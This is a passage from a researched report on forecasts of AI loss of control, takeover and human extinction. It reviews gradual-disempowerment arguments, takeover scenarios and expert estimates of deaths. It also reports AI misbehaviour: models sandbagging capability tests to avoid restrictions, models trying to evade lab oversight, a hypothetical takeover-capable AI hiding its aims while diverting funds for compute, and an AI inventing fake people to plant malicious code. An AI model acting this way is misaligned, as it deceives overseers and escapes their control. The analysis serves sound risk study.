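Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest argument that a partial loss of control could become complete. They think humanity could permanently lose control even if no AI system tried to seize power and each one did what its owner asked. Their argument has six premises, some of which have far more evidence than others.

| Premise | Example | Observed or argued? |
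|---|---|---|
| Economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people, but nothing guarantees this | Shops stock coffee because customers want it | Observed, with many exceptions |
| People keep these systems in line by deliberate choices, and because the systems need human work and thought | A government needs taxpayers and soldiers | Largely observed |
| If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence | A strike fails because AI can do the strikers' jobs | Argued |
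| AI follows harmful incentives more effectively than people do | Recommendation software makes content more addictive | Partly observed |
| Failures in one system spread to others | Tobacco companies used their wealth to influence laws and culture | Observed in human institutions |
| Together, these failures leave people permanently unable to command resources or influence events | None so far | Argued |

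The argument depends heavily on the second premise. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Companies therefore need people both as customers and as employees. If AI did nearly all the work, people would earn little in wages, so they would lose most of their influence as customers as well as employees.

A government could respond by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this wouldn't solve the problem, because citizens would depend on the government for money and it would no longer need their taxes. They compare this with countries that live off oil revenue, whose governments can give less weight to what citizens want. Governments also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. If AI systems replaced them, that check would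 disappear as well.

The comparison with oil states suggests that governments become less responsive to their citizens when they need them less. But oil states still rely on human officials and soldiers, so the comparison cannot show how a government that needed almost nobody would behave.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than ever, with efficient public services and little crime, but most economic activity is no longer related to what they want. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet even basic needs, and Kulveit and colleagues consider extinction plausible.

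The milder outcome might involve no lockout. Everyone could keep their bank account and their vote, but voting would change very little because politicians would rely on AI systems to write the laws and carry them out. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a distinction by the philosopher Adam Bales: AI systems could incapacitate people by preventing them from getting what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the main part in deciding humanity's future. A frozen bank account is a small case of incapacitation. Someone who expects gradual disempowerment need not expect many frozen accounts along the way, so they might have little reason to change their forecast if there were none.

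The largest gap in the argument is the step from drift to irreversible drift. Companies, governments and cultures could all drift away from what people want and still be correctable. The drift becomes irreversible only if every way of correcting it fails, and keeps failing. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that handing over authority isn't enough to make the loss of control irreversible, because people may still have the right to decide, a replacement for the AI system, or institutions that can change the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues argue that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. That is a good reason for concern, but it doesn't show that people would be unable to stop it once they could see what was going wrong.

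### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. In Jedlička's reading, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and largely ignore the opposite feedback, in which harm provokes resistance that slows adoption.

Workers have often resisted new technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects resistance to AI to be better organised than earlier protests, because many of the workers it threatens are skilled professionals.

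*Gradual Disempowerment* anticipates part of this objection. Companies can spend their AI profits on influencing politics and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to agree on a response. Governments can use AI to monitor citizens and break up protests before they grow. Jedlička finds it implausible that society would stay so passive, and the paper does discuss how resistance might fail much more than how it might succeed.

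The history doesn't clearly favour either side. The machine-breakers did not stop mechanisation, and Jedlička grants that the direct effects of their revolts were often short-lived. Many workers nevertheless ended up with much higher wages after earlier waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that this happened because the economy still needed human workers, which they expect to change. If so, past recoveries are weak evidence about a future in which AI can do almost every job, but better evidence about the next few years, when employers will still need many people.

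Jedlička also argues that countries will adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. For example, the European Union has strong protections for workers, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies. This matters because Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that is global as well as permanent. A country that kept human bankers and officials could show others how to manage without AI, and lend them experienced staff. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably reply that competition between countries puts those that hold back at a serious disadvantage. But a country can fall behind economically without losing the ability to govern itself.

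Early decisions can be hard to undo, which could help or hurt. In 1846, the British Parliament settled a dispute over how far apart to lay railway tracks, which Jedlička uses to show how a single political decision can direct a whole industry. If banks build their systems around AI decisions that no employee can override, changing those systems later could be very expensive. A law requiring from the start that people be able to override AI decisions might be just as hard to undo.

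A sudden lockout would probably provoke more resistance than a slow drift, because it has obvious victims who know what they have lost and whom to blame. Customers might also act before any court or regulator did. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank that fails because its customers wrongly believe it will fail and all withdraw their money. A rumour that an AI system was about to freeze accounts could make a bank fail in the same way. The failure would do a lot of damage, but it would also give other banks a strong reason to put people back in charge.

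Governments also have physical force. An AI system that controls a bank's accounts doesn't automatically control the police, the army or the power supply, and technicians can disconnect the computers it runs on. But if a country depends on the system to process its payments, disconnecting it would also stop wages and food deliveries. A government that had kept a simpler backup payment system could act much sooner.

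Military force protects people only while they control it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military AI could decline gradually, without anyone noticing until it is gone. It also notes that researchers lack a formal framework for defining this decline, which makes it hard to detect. Control over weapons therefore seems more important to watch than control over bank accounts.

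An early failure could also lead to stricter rules, although forecasters disagree about whether such a failure would reduce the overall risk. Some of the legal basis already exists. Stix and colleagues note that a California law requires developers of advanced AI to identify and report loss-of-control incidents, and that the European Union's code of practice requires them to assess the risk. A lockout in 2028 would happen while banks and permit offices still had staff who remembered how to work without AI. The same lockout twenty years later might be much harder to reverse, so an early failure could make a later, permanent one less likely.

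### A sudden takeover could skip the early stage

Control could also disappear all at once. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reviews what experts have written about advanced AI. Those who fear extinction or permanent disempowerment describe routes ranging from a gradual handover to a sudden takeover by a single system that had seemed cooperative. In a sudden takeover, banks, elections and telephone networks might work normally until the day it happened.

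An AI system that ran a bank and was capable of taking over would have good reason to keep the bank working. If it froze a million accounts, engineers would investigate, governments might restrict AI systems, and it could lose the access it needed. The system would do better to run the bank well and perhaps divert small sums to pay for more computers.

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* compares training an AI model to training a dog. An owner who scolds the dog for jumping on the sofa may teach it to stay off only when the owner is at home. Similarly, in experiments, some AI models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Such behaviour doesn't show that a model plans to take over, but it is a reason to treat good conduct under observation as limited evidence of good conduct elsewhere.

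The absence of a lockout might provide little reassurance. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the leading AI systems are dangerous, meaning misaligned and eventually able to take over. If they aren't dangerous, she still expects a 10% chance of a lockout by 2030, because of ordinary faults and harsh governments. How a few years without a lockout should change her estimate of the danger depends on how careful she thinks dangerous systems would be.

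| If dangerous AI systems would be | Chance that they cause a lockout by 2030 | Chance that AI systems are dangerous, if no lockout happens |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 40% | 7% |
| Careful | 5% | 10.5% |

Clumsy: (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.07

Careful: (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.105

A few years without a lockout should reassure her somewhat if dangerous systems would be clumsy, but should make her very slightly more worried if they would be careful enough to cause fewer lockouts than ordinary software.

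This argument has a limit, because hiding well is an advanced ability. Before developers build a system that can conceal its aims from everyone, they will probably build weaker ones that try and fail. Many companies are developing AI, so every dangerous system would have to stay hidden every time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that when models have tried to evade oversight in laboratories, they have usually made basic mistakes or been caught. This suggests that the earliest signs of a sudden takeover are more likely to appear in safety tests than in bank accounts. Finding no such signs in tests would be more reassuring than seeing no lockouts, but researchers have already found some signs.

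## From AI takeover to extinction: arguments and estimates

Everyone could still be alive when the loss of control is complete and misaligned AI systems hold the power that governments, companies and armies used to hold. A forecast of extinction therefore also needs the probability that a takeover ends with everyone dead.

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster gives AI takeover a 20% chance and thinks one takeover in four would kill everyone, so her forecast of extinction by this route is 5%. If a lockout from bank accounts raised her forecast of takeover to 40%, her forecast of extinction would rise to 10%. If she instead thought nine takeovers in ten would kill everyone, the lockout would raise her forecast of extinction from 18% to 36%. The relative risk is 2 in both cases. The share of takeovers she expects to kill everyone therefore has a large effect on her forecast of extinction,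 but it affects the relative risk only if the lockout also changes her view of what AI systems would do after taking over.

Widely quoted "p(doom)" figures, which are people's best guesses at the chance of an AI catastrophe, don't help much with this step. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that only some of the people who give these figures mean literal extinction, so the figures have the same problem as the combined survey questions.

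### Greenblatt's three routes to death

Ryan Greenblatt gives the most detailed estimate, in 2025 notes for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt calls them low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. They define a takeover as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all power, excluding cases where the systems gain it through deals with people that they then largely honour. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about 50% of living people on average, counting both scenarios where everyone dies and scenarios where almost nobody does.

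Greenblatt uses "extinction" to mean that every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover, and because of it. McCaslin and colleagues set a deadline of 2100 but allow for a few thousand survivors. If AI systems took over in 2060 and the last people died in 2200, Greenblatt would count it as extinction and McCaslin and colleagues wouldn't. Greenblatt also counts people as dead if AI systems alter their minds without their consent, so drastically that they become completely different people.

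| Route | Chance that many people die | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| The AI systems' industry makes Earth unliveable | 25% | 15% |
| The AI systems want people dead or drastically changed | 8% | 4% |
| The AI systems kill people to gain or keep power | Not given (25% of people die on average) | 5% |

The last column adds up to 24%, roughly Greenblatt's total. In the 75% of cases without extinction, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, which gives the average for all takeovers:

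0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

In the largest route to extinction, people die as a side effect of industrial growth, even if the AI systems in full control aren't hostile. The systems might build factories, power stations and computers at an enormous and growing scale. The heat and pollution could boil the oceans, or the systems could take the planet apart for materials. If they didn't care about people at all and nobody gave them a reason to, Greenblatt expects everyone to die.

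But the AI systems would give up very little by sparing people. They could put everyone in shelters during the work, which would probably delay it by less than a month. Because the universe is expanding, some distant galaxies would move out of reach during that delay. Greenblatt estimates this permanent loss at well under a billionth of everything the AI systems could eventually use. Even a very weak preference for keeping people alive might therefore be enough.

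Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI systems would have at least this weak wish, and a 20% chance that it wouldn't be enough:

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

A weak wish to protect people could fail in three main ways. The AI systems might be so impatient that a month's delay seems a serious loss to them. Several AI systems might be racing one another, so that any system that stopped to build shelters would lose a large part of its share. Or they might never act on the wish, as people and organisations often neglect their lowest priorities. Greenblatt then adjusts slightly for stronger wishes to protect people and for AI systems that don't want rapid growth, which brings the chance of avoiding mass death by this route to about 75%.

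The number of deaths during the takeover is harder to guess. AI systems that were only slightly stronger than humanity might have to kill many people to be sure of winning, and failed takeover attempts by other systems could kill many more. Much stronger systems would have less reason to kill people, and might want human allies for a time. Greenblatt was partly persuaded by the observation that human coups usually kill only a small share of a country's people.

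Several readers of the Redwood Research notes objected that coup leaders want people to rule over, and AI systems wouldn't. Greenblatt replied that rulers who live off mineral exports don't need many of their citizens either, but one reader pointed out that mass murder would bring sanctions that stopped those exports. Greenblatt's better argument, which doesn't depend on coups, is that an AI system gradually gaining power would risk a fierce response if it killed many people early on, and by the time it could do so safely, the killing would hardly improve its position.

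### Would AI systems care even slightly?

Greenblatt's estimate depends heavily on the 85%. The wish could come from the AI systems' own values. Developers train them on human writing and for commercial use, and Greenblatt thinks this alone could leave them with some respect for what existing people want. The wish could also come from trade. The AI systems might expect to meet aliens who would reward them for having kept humanity alive. They might also take part in "acausal trade", in which two parties who can never communicate each do something the other values, because each predicts that the other will reason in the same way.

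In a later discussion with readers, Greenblatt put the chance that AI systems would care enough for their own reasons at 35%. The chance that trade would give them enough of a reason was 75%, provided the AI systems cared about such trade and nobody offered them more for something else. If the two were independent and those provisos held, at least one reason would exist 84% of the time:

1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 0.84

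So most of the optimism comes from trade, which is by far the more speculative of the two. Someone who accepted the 35% but gave no weight to trade would reach a much darker conclusion. Even if the wish were sufficient 85% of the time, it would save most people from the AI systems' industry in only about 30% of takeovers:

0.35 × 0.85 ≈ 0.30

The chance of mass death by this route alone would then be about 70%, not 25%.

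One reader thought there was at most a 10–15% chance that AI systems would care about people even a little, and about a 1% chance that training would leave them with a suitable preference. The reader argued that anyone who could make an AI system care about real people would already have solved so much of the alignment problem that a takeover probably wouldn't happen.

Another reader questioned whether caring slightly about something leads anyone to devote a small share of their resources to it. Someone who gets $5 worth of pleasure from a peach and 5 cents' worth from an apple buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Even a billionth of the reachable universe is a vast amount of matter, so an AI system could similarly prefer a world with people to the same world without them, but prefer one more galaxy to either.

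Greenblatt answered that this describes a different kind of caring. Most people wouldn't kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy, however much they could build with it, because they respect the wishes of those who already live there. An AI system with a trace of the same attitude would leave people alone. Critics replied that humans are a single example, and that minds with a different origin may not share this attitude. This is a fair point, but AI systems don't have an entirely separate origin, since they learn from what people write. It is unclear whether a system that had betrayed its developers would still have any of this respect.

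An AI system with a weak fondness for humans might also satisfy it with something that takes fewer resources or is more pleasing than real humans. People similarly satisfy some of their fondness for animals with plush toys.

After more thought, Greenblatt raised the estimated chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity from about 25% to about 35%, and the estimated chance of something like extinction, apparently by the same route, from 15% to 25%. Greenblatt didn't publish a new total, but adding the unchanged 4% and 5% for the other two routes to the 25% gives about a third.

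### Soares: indifference would be enough

Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI system completely indifferent to people would kill them for the reason Eliezer Yudkowsky gave: "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Living things contain energy that the system could use to work a little faster. It could also surround the sun with collectors to capture its light, which would freeze Earth. Even if there is far more energy elsewhere in the universe, the system could take that as well as the energy here.

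People who had just built one superintelligence might also build another, which could threaten the first even if people on their own could not. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them forever.

Some readers point out that people haven't killed all the cows, and Soares replies that nobody can yet turn a cow's atoms into something more useful than a cow. The number of horses fell sharply after cars replaced them, and the remaining horses survive because some people like them. An AI system that liked people might similarly keep them alive, but Soares believes that making a superintelligence care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it fully.

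He and Yudkowsky make the wider case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that everyone dies than that AI keeps people alive. They intend the book's title as a warning rather than a claim of certainty, much as someone might shout to a friend about to drink poison that it will kill them, even though a doctor might just save the friend's life.

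Their claim isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's because it starts from a world that rushes to build smarter-than-human AI, and so covers both the takeover and the deaths that follow. If extinction is overwhelmingly likely from that starting point and can only happen through a takeover, it must be at least as likely once the takeover has happened.

### Christiano: nearer 50% than 99%

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Soares in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*. He put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths nearer 50% than 99%. He also complained that Soares hadn't properly explained why it was even as high as 50%.

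Christiano's main objection is that an AI system would gain very little by killing everyone, perhaps a billionth or a trillionth more resources. Even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh that gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and even on honouring gods they doubt exist. He knows of no convincing account of AI psychology on which such systems would certainly not care at all about people.

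He thought that a very powerful system, at least, could also deal with the threat from a rival AI using few resources. Another participant estimated that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with what people need to stay alive.

Christiano's 50% comes largely from dangers that Soares emphasises less. He thinks the most likely is a war between powerful AI systems. A delay of a few days hardly matters to AI systems as a whole, but it could decide which of two rivals wins, so neither could risk slowing down to keep Earth liveable. He also thinks weak AI systems might kill people to win, or carry out threats to make governments back down. And some systems might have goals that conflict with human survival, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre.

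Extinction would involve billions of deaths, so if Christiano's figure is right, the chance of extinction after a takeover is at most about 50%. It could be lower, because billions of people could die without humanity going extinct. For example, 4 billion deaths would leave about half of humanity alive.

Soares agreed that he hadn't thought about the question much. He expects one AI system to win quickly, so he sees less danger from long fights over resources. He also conceded it was moderately likely that an AI system would care a little about something resembling humans. But he thinks it would probably build an improved version of humans instead of keeping the existing ones, and he counts that as killing everyone. Some of his disagreement with Christiano is therefore about what counts as survival.

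### Levin: few deaths or extinction

John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, thinks outcomes in which roughly half of humanity dies are very unlikely. He argues that people who saw the oceans starting to heat up would fight back, and that either they would win or the AI system would decide to exterminate them. He also argues that protections tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of room, and an army can protect a population from massacre until the army loses.

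Levin compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill about half of the people on the plane. An AI system would similarly need a narrow range of abilities and intentions to kill about half of humanity.

These arguments seem to apply better to a struggle for power than to what happens afterwards. In Greenblatt's scenario, the AI systems already have effectively all the power when their industry starts to heat the planet, so resistance might not force them to exterminate anyone. Humanity is also spread over every continent, unlike the passengers on an airliner. Levin's separate argument, which these objections would not affect, is that current AI models often behave erratically when they defy people, instead of calculating what would serve their goals. A system like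 that might not spare people even if doing so would require little of it, as Greenblatt argues.

Levin gives these probabilities:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny fraction of people kept alive as if in a zoo | 29% |
| AI kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| AI kills fewer than 1% of people | 63% |

Levin adds that about 89% of people would die on average if AI took over. The three probabilities can't also be conditional on a takeover, because they would then imply average deaths of at most about 38%, even if 99% of people died in the middle row's worlds, the most that row allows. They must cover all futures, with or without a takeover.

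The 89% makes sense if Levin counts the first two rows as takeovers, a total of 37%, and assumes that about half of humanity dies in the middle row:

(0.29 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37 ≈ 0.89

On this reading, 29 of every 37 takeovers, or 78%, end in extinction or in a human zoo. A takeover would therefore usually be lethal, and most of Levin's outcomes with few deaths are worlds where AI never takes over. The calculation excludes takeovers that kill almost nobody. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points in the last row, the 78% would fall to 62%.

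The estimates look less contradictory once each one stands next to the event it describes.

| Who | Figure | Event | Assumes a takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, early comment | 33% | AI kills literally everyone | Yes |
| Greenblatt, revision of that comment | 20% | AI kills more than 99% of people | Yes |
| Greenblatt, 2025 notes | 25% | Every human is dead within 300 years | Yes |
| Greenblatt, 2025 notes | 50% | Average share of living people who die | Yes |
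| Greenblatt, after the notes | 35% | Industrial growth kills more than half of humanity | Yes |
| Greenblatt, after the notes | 25% | Something like extinction, apparently from industrial growth | Yes |
| Christiano | About 50% | Billions of people die | Yes |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Overwhelmingly likely | Everyone dies | No, assumes a rush to build smarter-than-human AI |
| Levin | 29% | Extinction, or a few people in a zoo | No |
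| Levin | 89% | Average share of people who die | Yes |
| Implied by Levin's figures | 78% | Extinction, or a few people in a zoo | Yes |

In an early comment in the discussion of Soares's essay, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that AI would kill more than 99% of people and, if so, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. Greenblatt has since revised these views down and then up again, so a difference of ten percentage points between two people's estimates here doesn't mean much. Carlsmith's 95% for his last premise doesn't belong in the table because it isn't about deaths.

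### Could AI systems kill everyone if they tried?

All these estimates depend on the assumption that AI systems in control of the world would be able to kill everyone. Three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined whether this was physically possible, leaving aside whether an AI system would want to do it. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the work, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed, and then tried to disprove it.

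| Scenario | RAND's conclusion | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | There are too few weapons to reach everyone or ruin all farmland |
| Engineered pandemics | Possible, but the team couldn't say how likely | Isolated communities would survive the first wave |
| Deliberately overheating the planet | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | Somebody would have to hide a huge industrial effort |

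Humanity is so widely dispersed that any weapon would have difficulty killing everyone. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disaster would have to spare fewer than one person in 1.6 million to bring the population below the 5,000 in McCaslin and colleagues' definition. The survivors would also be the hardest people to reach, since many communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger.

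Dispersal protects people less against a change to the whole planet, because everyone shares the same atmosphere. That may be why the researchers took deliberate overheating so seriously. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, as calling this scenario a potential falsification of their hypothesis. The researchers also warn that several methods together could succeed where one would fail, and that a small surviving population might die out in the next natural disaster.

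Vermeer's team at RAND concluded that an AI system could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, controlled important physical systems, could persuade or deceive people for long enough, and could keep running without people to maintain it.

A takeover would already provide some of these. AI systems that run the world's factories, laboratories and armies control physical systems, and they have less need to deceive anyone because nobody could stop them. RAND's obstacles are therefore good reasons to doubt that an AI system could exterminate humanity from a weak position, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it could do so after a takeover. The AI systems would still need the aim of killing everyone and the ability to keep operating without people.

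The Existential Risk Observatory makes a similar argument in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Conquerors rarely need to kill a whole population. The Netherlands, with 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The group argues that once AI systems had taken control in a similar way, they could cause extinction by any method and at any speed, since they would have billions of years.

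The example shows that taking control can be much easier than killing everyone, but not that killing everyone would follow. Most of the Dutch survived the occupation. The unlimited time also supports the argument less when the forecast has a deadline, since an extinction in the year 3000 would not count toward a forecast of extinction by 2100.

Some readers of the Observatory's reply wanted a concrete example of a method that RAND had missed, and the industrial growth that worries Greenblatt and Christiano is one. RAND's researchers concluded that extinction was implausible unless somebody intended it, but none of the three scenarios they studied involved AI systems transforming the planet for their own purposes. People have destroyed the habitats of many species without intending to wipe those species out. RAND's finding about intent therefore shouldn't reassure anyone who thinks industrial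 growth is the main danger.

### AI's dependence on people

AI systems need electricity, spare parts and repairs, which people currently provide. RAND's researchers expect that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI runs on would almost certainly shut down. An AI system trying to keep itself running would therefore have to keep at least some people alive.

This protection would last only until robots could do the work. Suppose AI systems take over in 2045 but need human technicians until 2075. They would have a strong reason not to kill everyone before 2075, but that reason would no longer apply during the 25 years left before the 2100 deadline. RAND's team thought that using a pandemic to cause extinction would require capable robots to be common. The Existential Risk Observatory replies that such robots may not be far off, and that AI systems could meanwhile hire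 people or trick them into helping.

AI systems that depended on human workers would also have a reason to prevent human extinction, but less reason to keep most people alive. If they needed 10 million workers, they could let more than 99% of humanity die and still have enough. Those deaths would not count as extinction because some people would survive.

A takeover in the early 2030s would probably involve AI systems that still depended on people, which makes rapid extinction less likely. But these systems would also be weaker than later ones, and Greenblatt and Christiano both expect weaker systems to kill more people in order to win. An early takeover might therefore be bloodier than a late one but less likely to kill everyone, at least at first. RAND's analysis also does not rule out that an AI system would misjudge how much it needed people and destroy itself along with them.

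### Comparisons with earlier events

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff starts from historical frequencies. Superhuman AI is new, but it belongs to wider classes of events, such as threatening inventions, suspected extinction threats and the arrival of a much more intelligent species. A forecaster can start from how often such events led to disaster, then raise or lower the estimate based on other arguments.

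Estimates of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2070 range from about 0.01% to 17%, depending on the classes and the method of averaging, with averages from 0.03% to 4%. Estimates of the chance that AI will control the resources that people now control range from 5% to 60%, with averages from 16% to 26%. Freitas-Groff concludes that AI control of the world is much more likely than extinction.

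Most of the figures for control are shares of resources, not probabilities, so dividing 4% by 20% does not show that one takeover in five would end in extinction. An expected share of 20% could mean that AI systems have a one in five chance of controlling everything, but it could also mean that they will certainly control a fifth of everything, which would not resemble a takeover.

One of the classes is more informative about what follows a takeover. Freitas-Groff looks at what happened to other animals after humans appeared, and divides most of the extinction rates by the number of great ape or primate species, because the other species in those groups didn't cause extinctions on this scale. The division is reasonable for someone who doesn't know whether a newly intelligent species will come to dominate, but someone who assumes that AI has already taken over should leave it out, because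 humans are the species that did take over.

| Animals affected by humans | Share extinct |
|---|---|
| Genera (groups of related species) of very large animals | 67% |
| Species of very large animals | 50% |
| Species of large and medium-sized mammals | 34% |
| All mammal species, projected over the next 100 years | 16% |

The first three rows cover extinctions that happened over tens of thousands of years, as people spread around the world. They suggest that species dominated by a more intelligent one often die out, but that many survive. Most of the species that died out were large, and large animals are usually few in number and slow to breed. Humans are numerous and adaptable, so they may be closer to the mammals in the last row. But an AI might take apart the planet or cover it with machines, which humans have never tried to do. The comparison is a reason to doubt probabilities very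 close to 0% or 100%, but it gives little help in choosing a figure in between.

### What would put the chance near 10% or near 90%

Greenblatt's three routes show what someone must believe to reach a very low or very high figure. Humanity avoids extinction only if it survives all three. The figures in the outer columns below are invented, and the calculation treats the routes as independent.

| Chance that everyone dies from | Near 10% | Greenblatt's notes | Near 90% |
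|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| A wish to kill or change people | 2% | 4% | 15% |
| The struggle for power | 3% | 5% | 40% |
| Any of these | 10% | 22% | 90% |

For the low column: 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.10

For the high column: 1 − 0.20 × 0.85 × 0.60 ≈ 0.90

For the chance of extinction to stay near 10%, AI systems must almost always have some reason to keep people alive, and act on it. They would need to respect people's wishes a little, or expect a reward from others who cared. They would also have to avoid fighting one another, or at least agree to keep Earth liveable while they fought. And they would have to gain power without much killing, perhaps because people had already handed most of it over. Someone who expects the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could easily accept the last condition, since nobody would need to win a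 war.

A figure near 90% requires most of these protections to fail. A misaligned AI system could still care slightly about people, so misalignment alone is not enough. The system's values would have to give no weight to living humans, or be satisfied with some substitute for them. Any chance to trade for human survival would also have to be illusory, or another party would have to offer the system more. Intense competition between AI systems could have the same result even if each of them would prefer to spare people. The AI systems must also be able to run their machines without human help, and must either reach the last isolated survivors or make the whole planet unliveable.

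The most important of these questions is whether AI systems that had seized power would still care at all about the people they had taken it from, and the evidence doesn't settle it. For now, Greenblatt's middling figure seems more reasonable than either extreme, but it relies so heavily on trade that anyone sceptical about trade should choose a considerably higher one.

A forecaster must then adjust for the 2100 deadline. If she accepts a 25% chance of extinction within 300 years of a takeover, but thinks only 60% of those extinctions would happen by then, her estimate for this link falls to 15%. She should raise it to include cases in which AI systems keep fewer than 5,000 people alive, which Greenblatt doesn't count as extinction.

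## Real incidents compared with the forecast conditions

Some of the events that McCaslin and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine in 2023 resemble real incidents. Governments have used software to take money from hundreds of thousands of people who owed nothing, and in July 2026 an AI model invented fake people to try to get malicious code into real software. If any of these incidents met a condition in the study, researchers should be able to check whether the forecasters changed their minds as they said they would.

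### Money, votes and travel

The best-known automated systems fall short of the study's criteria for administrative disempowerment, though some come close on scale.

| System | Scale | Threshold | Why it probably wouldn't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK banks' account freezes, 2019/2020 | About 1.2% of the population, at one person per account | 1% for a year | The figure doesn't show who or what ordered the freezes, or how long they lasted |
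| Freezes at several Chinese banks, 2022 | About 0.03% of GDP | 0.5% of GDP for a year | Too small, and allegedly due to shareholders' fraud |
| Australia's Robodebt scheme, 2015–2019 | About 1.5% of the population | 1% for a year | The software did simple arithmetic |
| Dutch childcare benefits scandal | About 0.15% of the population | 1% for a year | Too few people, and officials made the decisions |
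| Voter registration checks in Georgia (US), 2018 | About 0.02% of voting-age Americans | 5% | Too few people, and they could still vote if they showed identification |
| US No Fly List, 2016 | At most 0.03% of residents | More than 3% for three months | Too few people, and officials chose them |

McCaslin and colleagues gave their forecasters the figures for the UK and Chinese banks and the No Fly List as comparisons. The thresholds are much harder to reach for travel than for money. The No Fly List would have to grow more than a hundredfold, while the UK freezes already affected enough accounts.

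Robodebt is the closest of these cases. The software divided welfare recipients' annual income from tax records evenly across fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported. When the figures didn't match, the government demanded repayment. It took about A$750 million from roughly 380,000 people who didn't owe it, and many waited more than a year for a refund. On a lenient reading, this might count as keeping people from "a non-trivial fraction" of their money, but the averaging formula would also have to count as an AI system.

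The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to pick out benefit applications for officials to check. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud and ordered many of them to repay tens of thousands of euros. Even if four people were affected for each accused parent, that would be only about 0.6% of the Dutch population.

People in both countries eventually reversed much of the harm. Australia refunded the money and held a public inquiry, and the Dutch government resigned in 2021. But the mistakes had continued for years by then, even though the software could not resist correction and ordinary officials could have switched it off.

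### Filtering the internet

The criterion for internet access is easier to meet, because it only requires that some legal parts of the internet be restricted for more than 10% of the population. China has blocked Google, Facebook and many other foreign sites for most of its people for over a decade. However, officials decide what to block, and the government could argue that the blocked services are illegal.

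A more recent example is Australia's law, in force since December 2025, that requires large social media platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Some platforms enforce it with AI that estimates a person's age from a selfie or how they use the service. By mid-January 2026, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That number is larger than 10% of Australia's population, which is about 2.8 million people, but one child can have several accounts, and AI did not identify all of the accounts. It is also debatable whether the AI systems or the law are responsible for the restriction.

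A broad reading of the criterion might therefore count Australia's rule. An even broader reading would count the automatic filtering that social media companies were already doing before the study began. The forecasters can't have read it that broadly, or they would have put the chance of administrative disempowerment near 100%, and their averages were 16% and 37%.

The Australian case would say very little about extinction. An elected parliament passed the law, the software carries it out, and another parliament could repeal it. Suppose a forecaster starts at 2% and thinks that nine in ten of the events that could satisfy the question would be official policies like this one, which wouldn't change her forecast. In the other one in ten, AI systems would act against their operators' wishes, and her forecast would rise to 12%. Her answer to the survey should be 3%:

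0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%

But if the event is an official policy, she should stay at 2%. The survey's relative risks, including the experts' 1.9, average over both kinds of event, so nobody should apply them automatically once it is clear which kind occurred. For someone who fears gradual disempowerment, however, a government handing more decisions to AI may be a warning sign even if the AI follows orders.

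### Deception during cybersecurity tests

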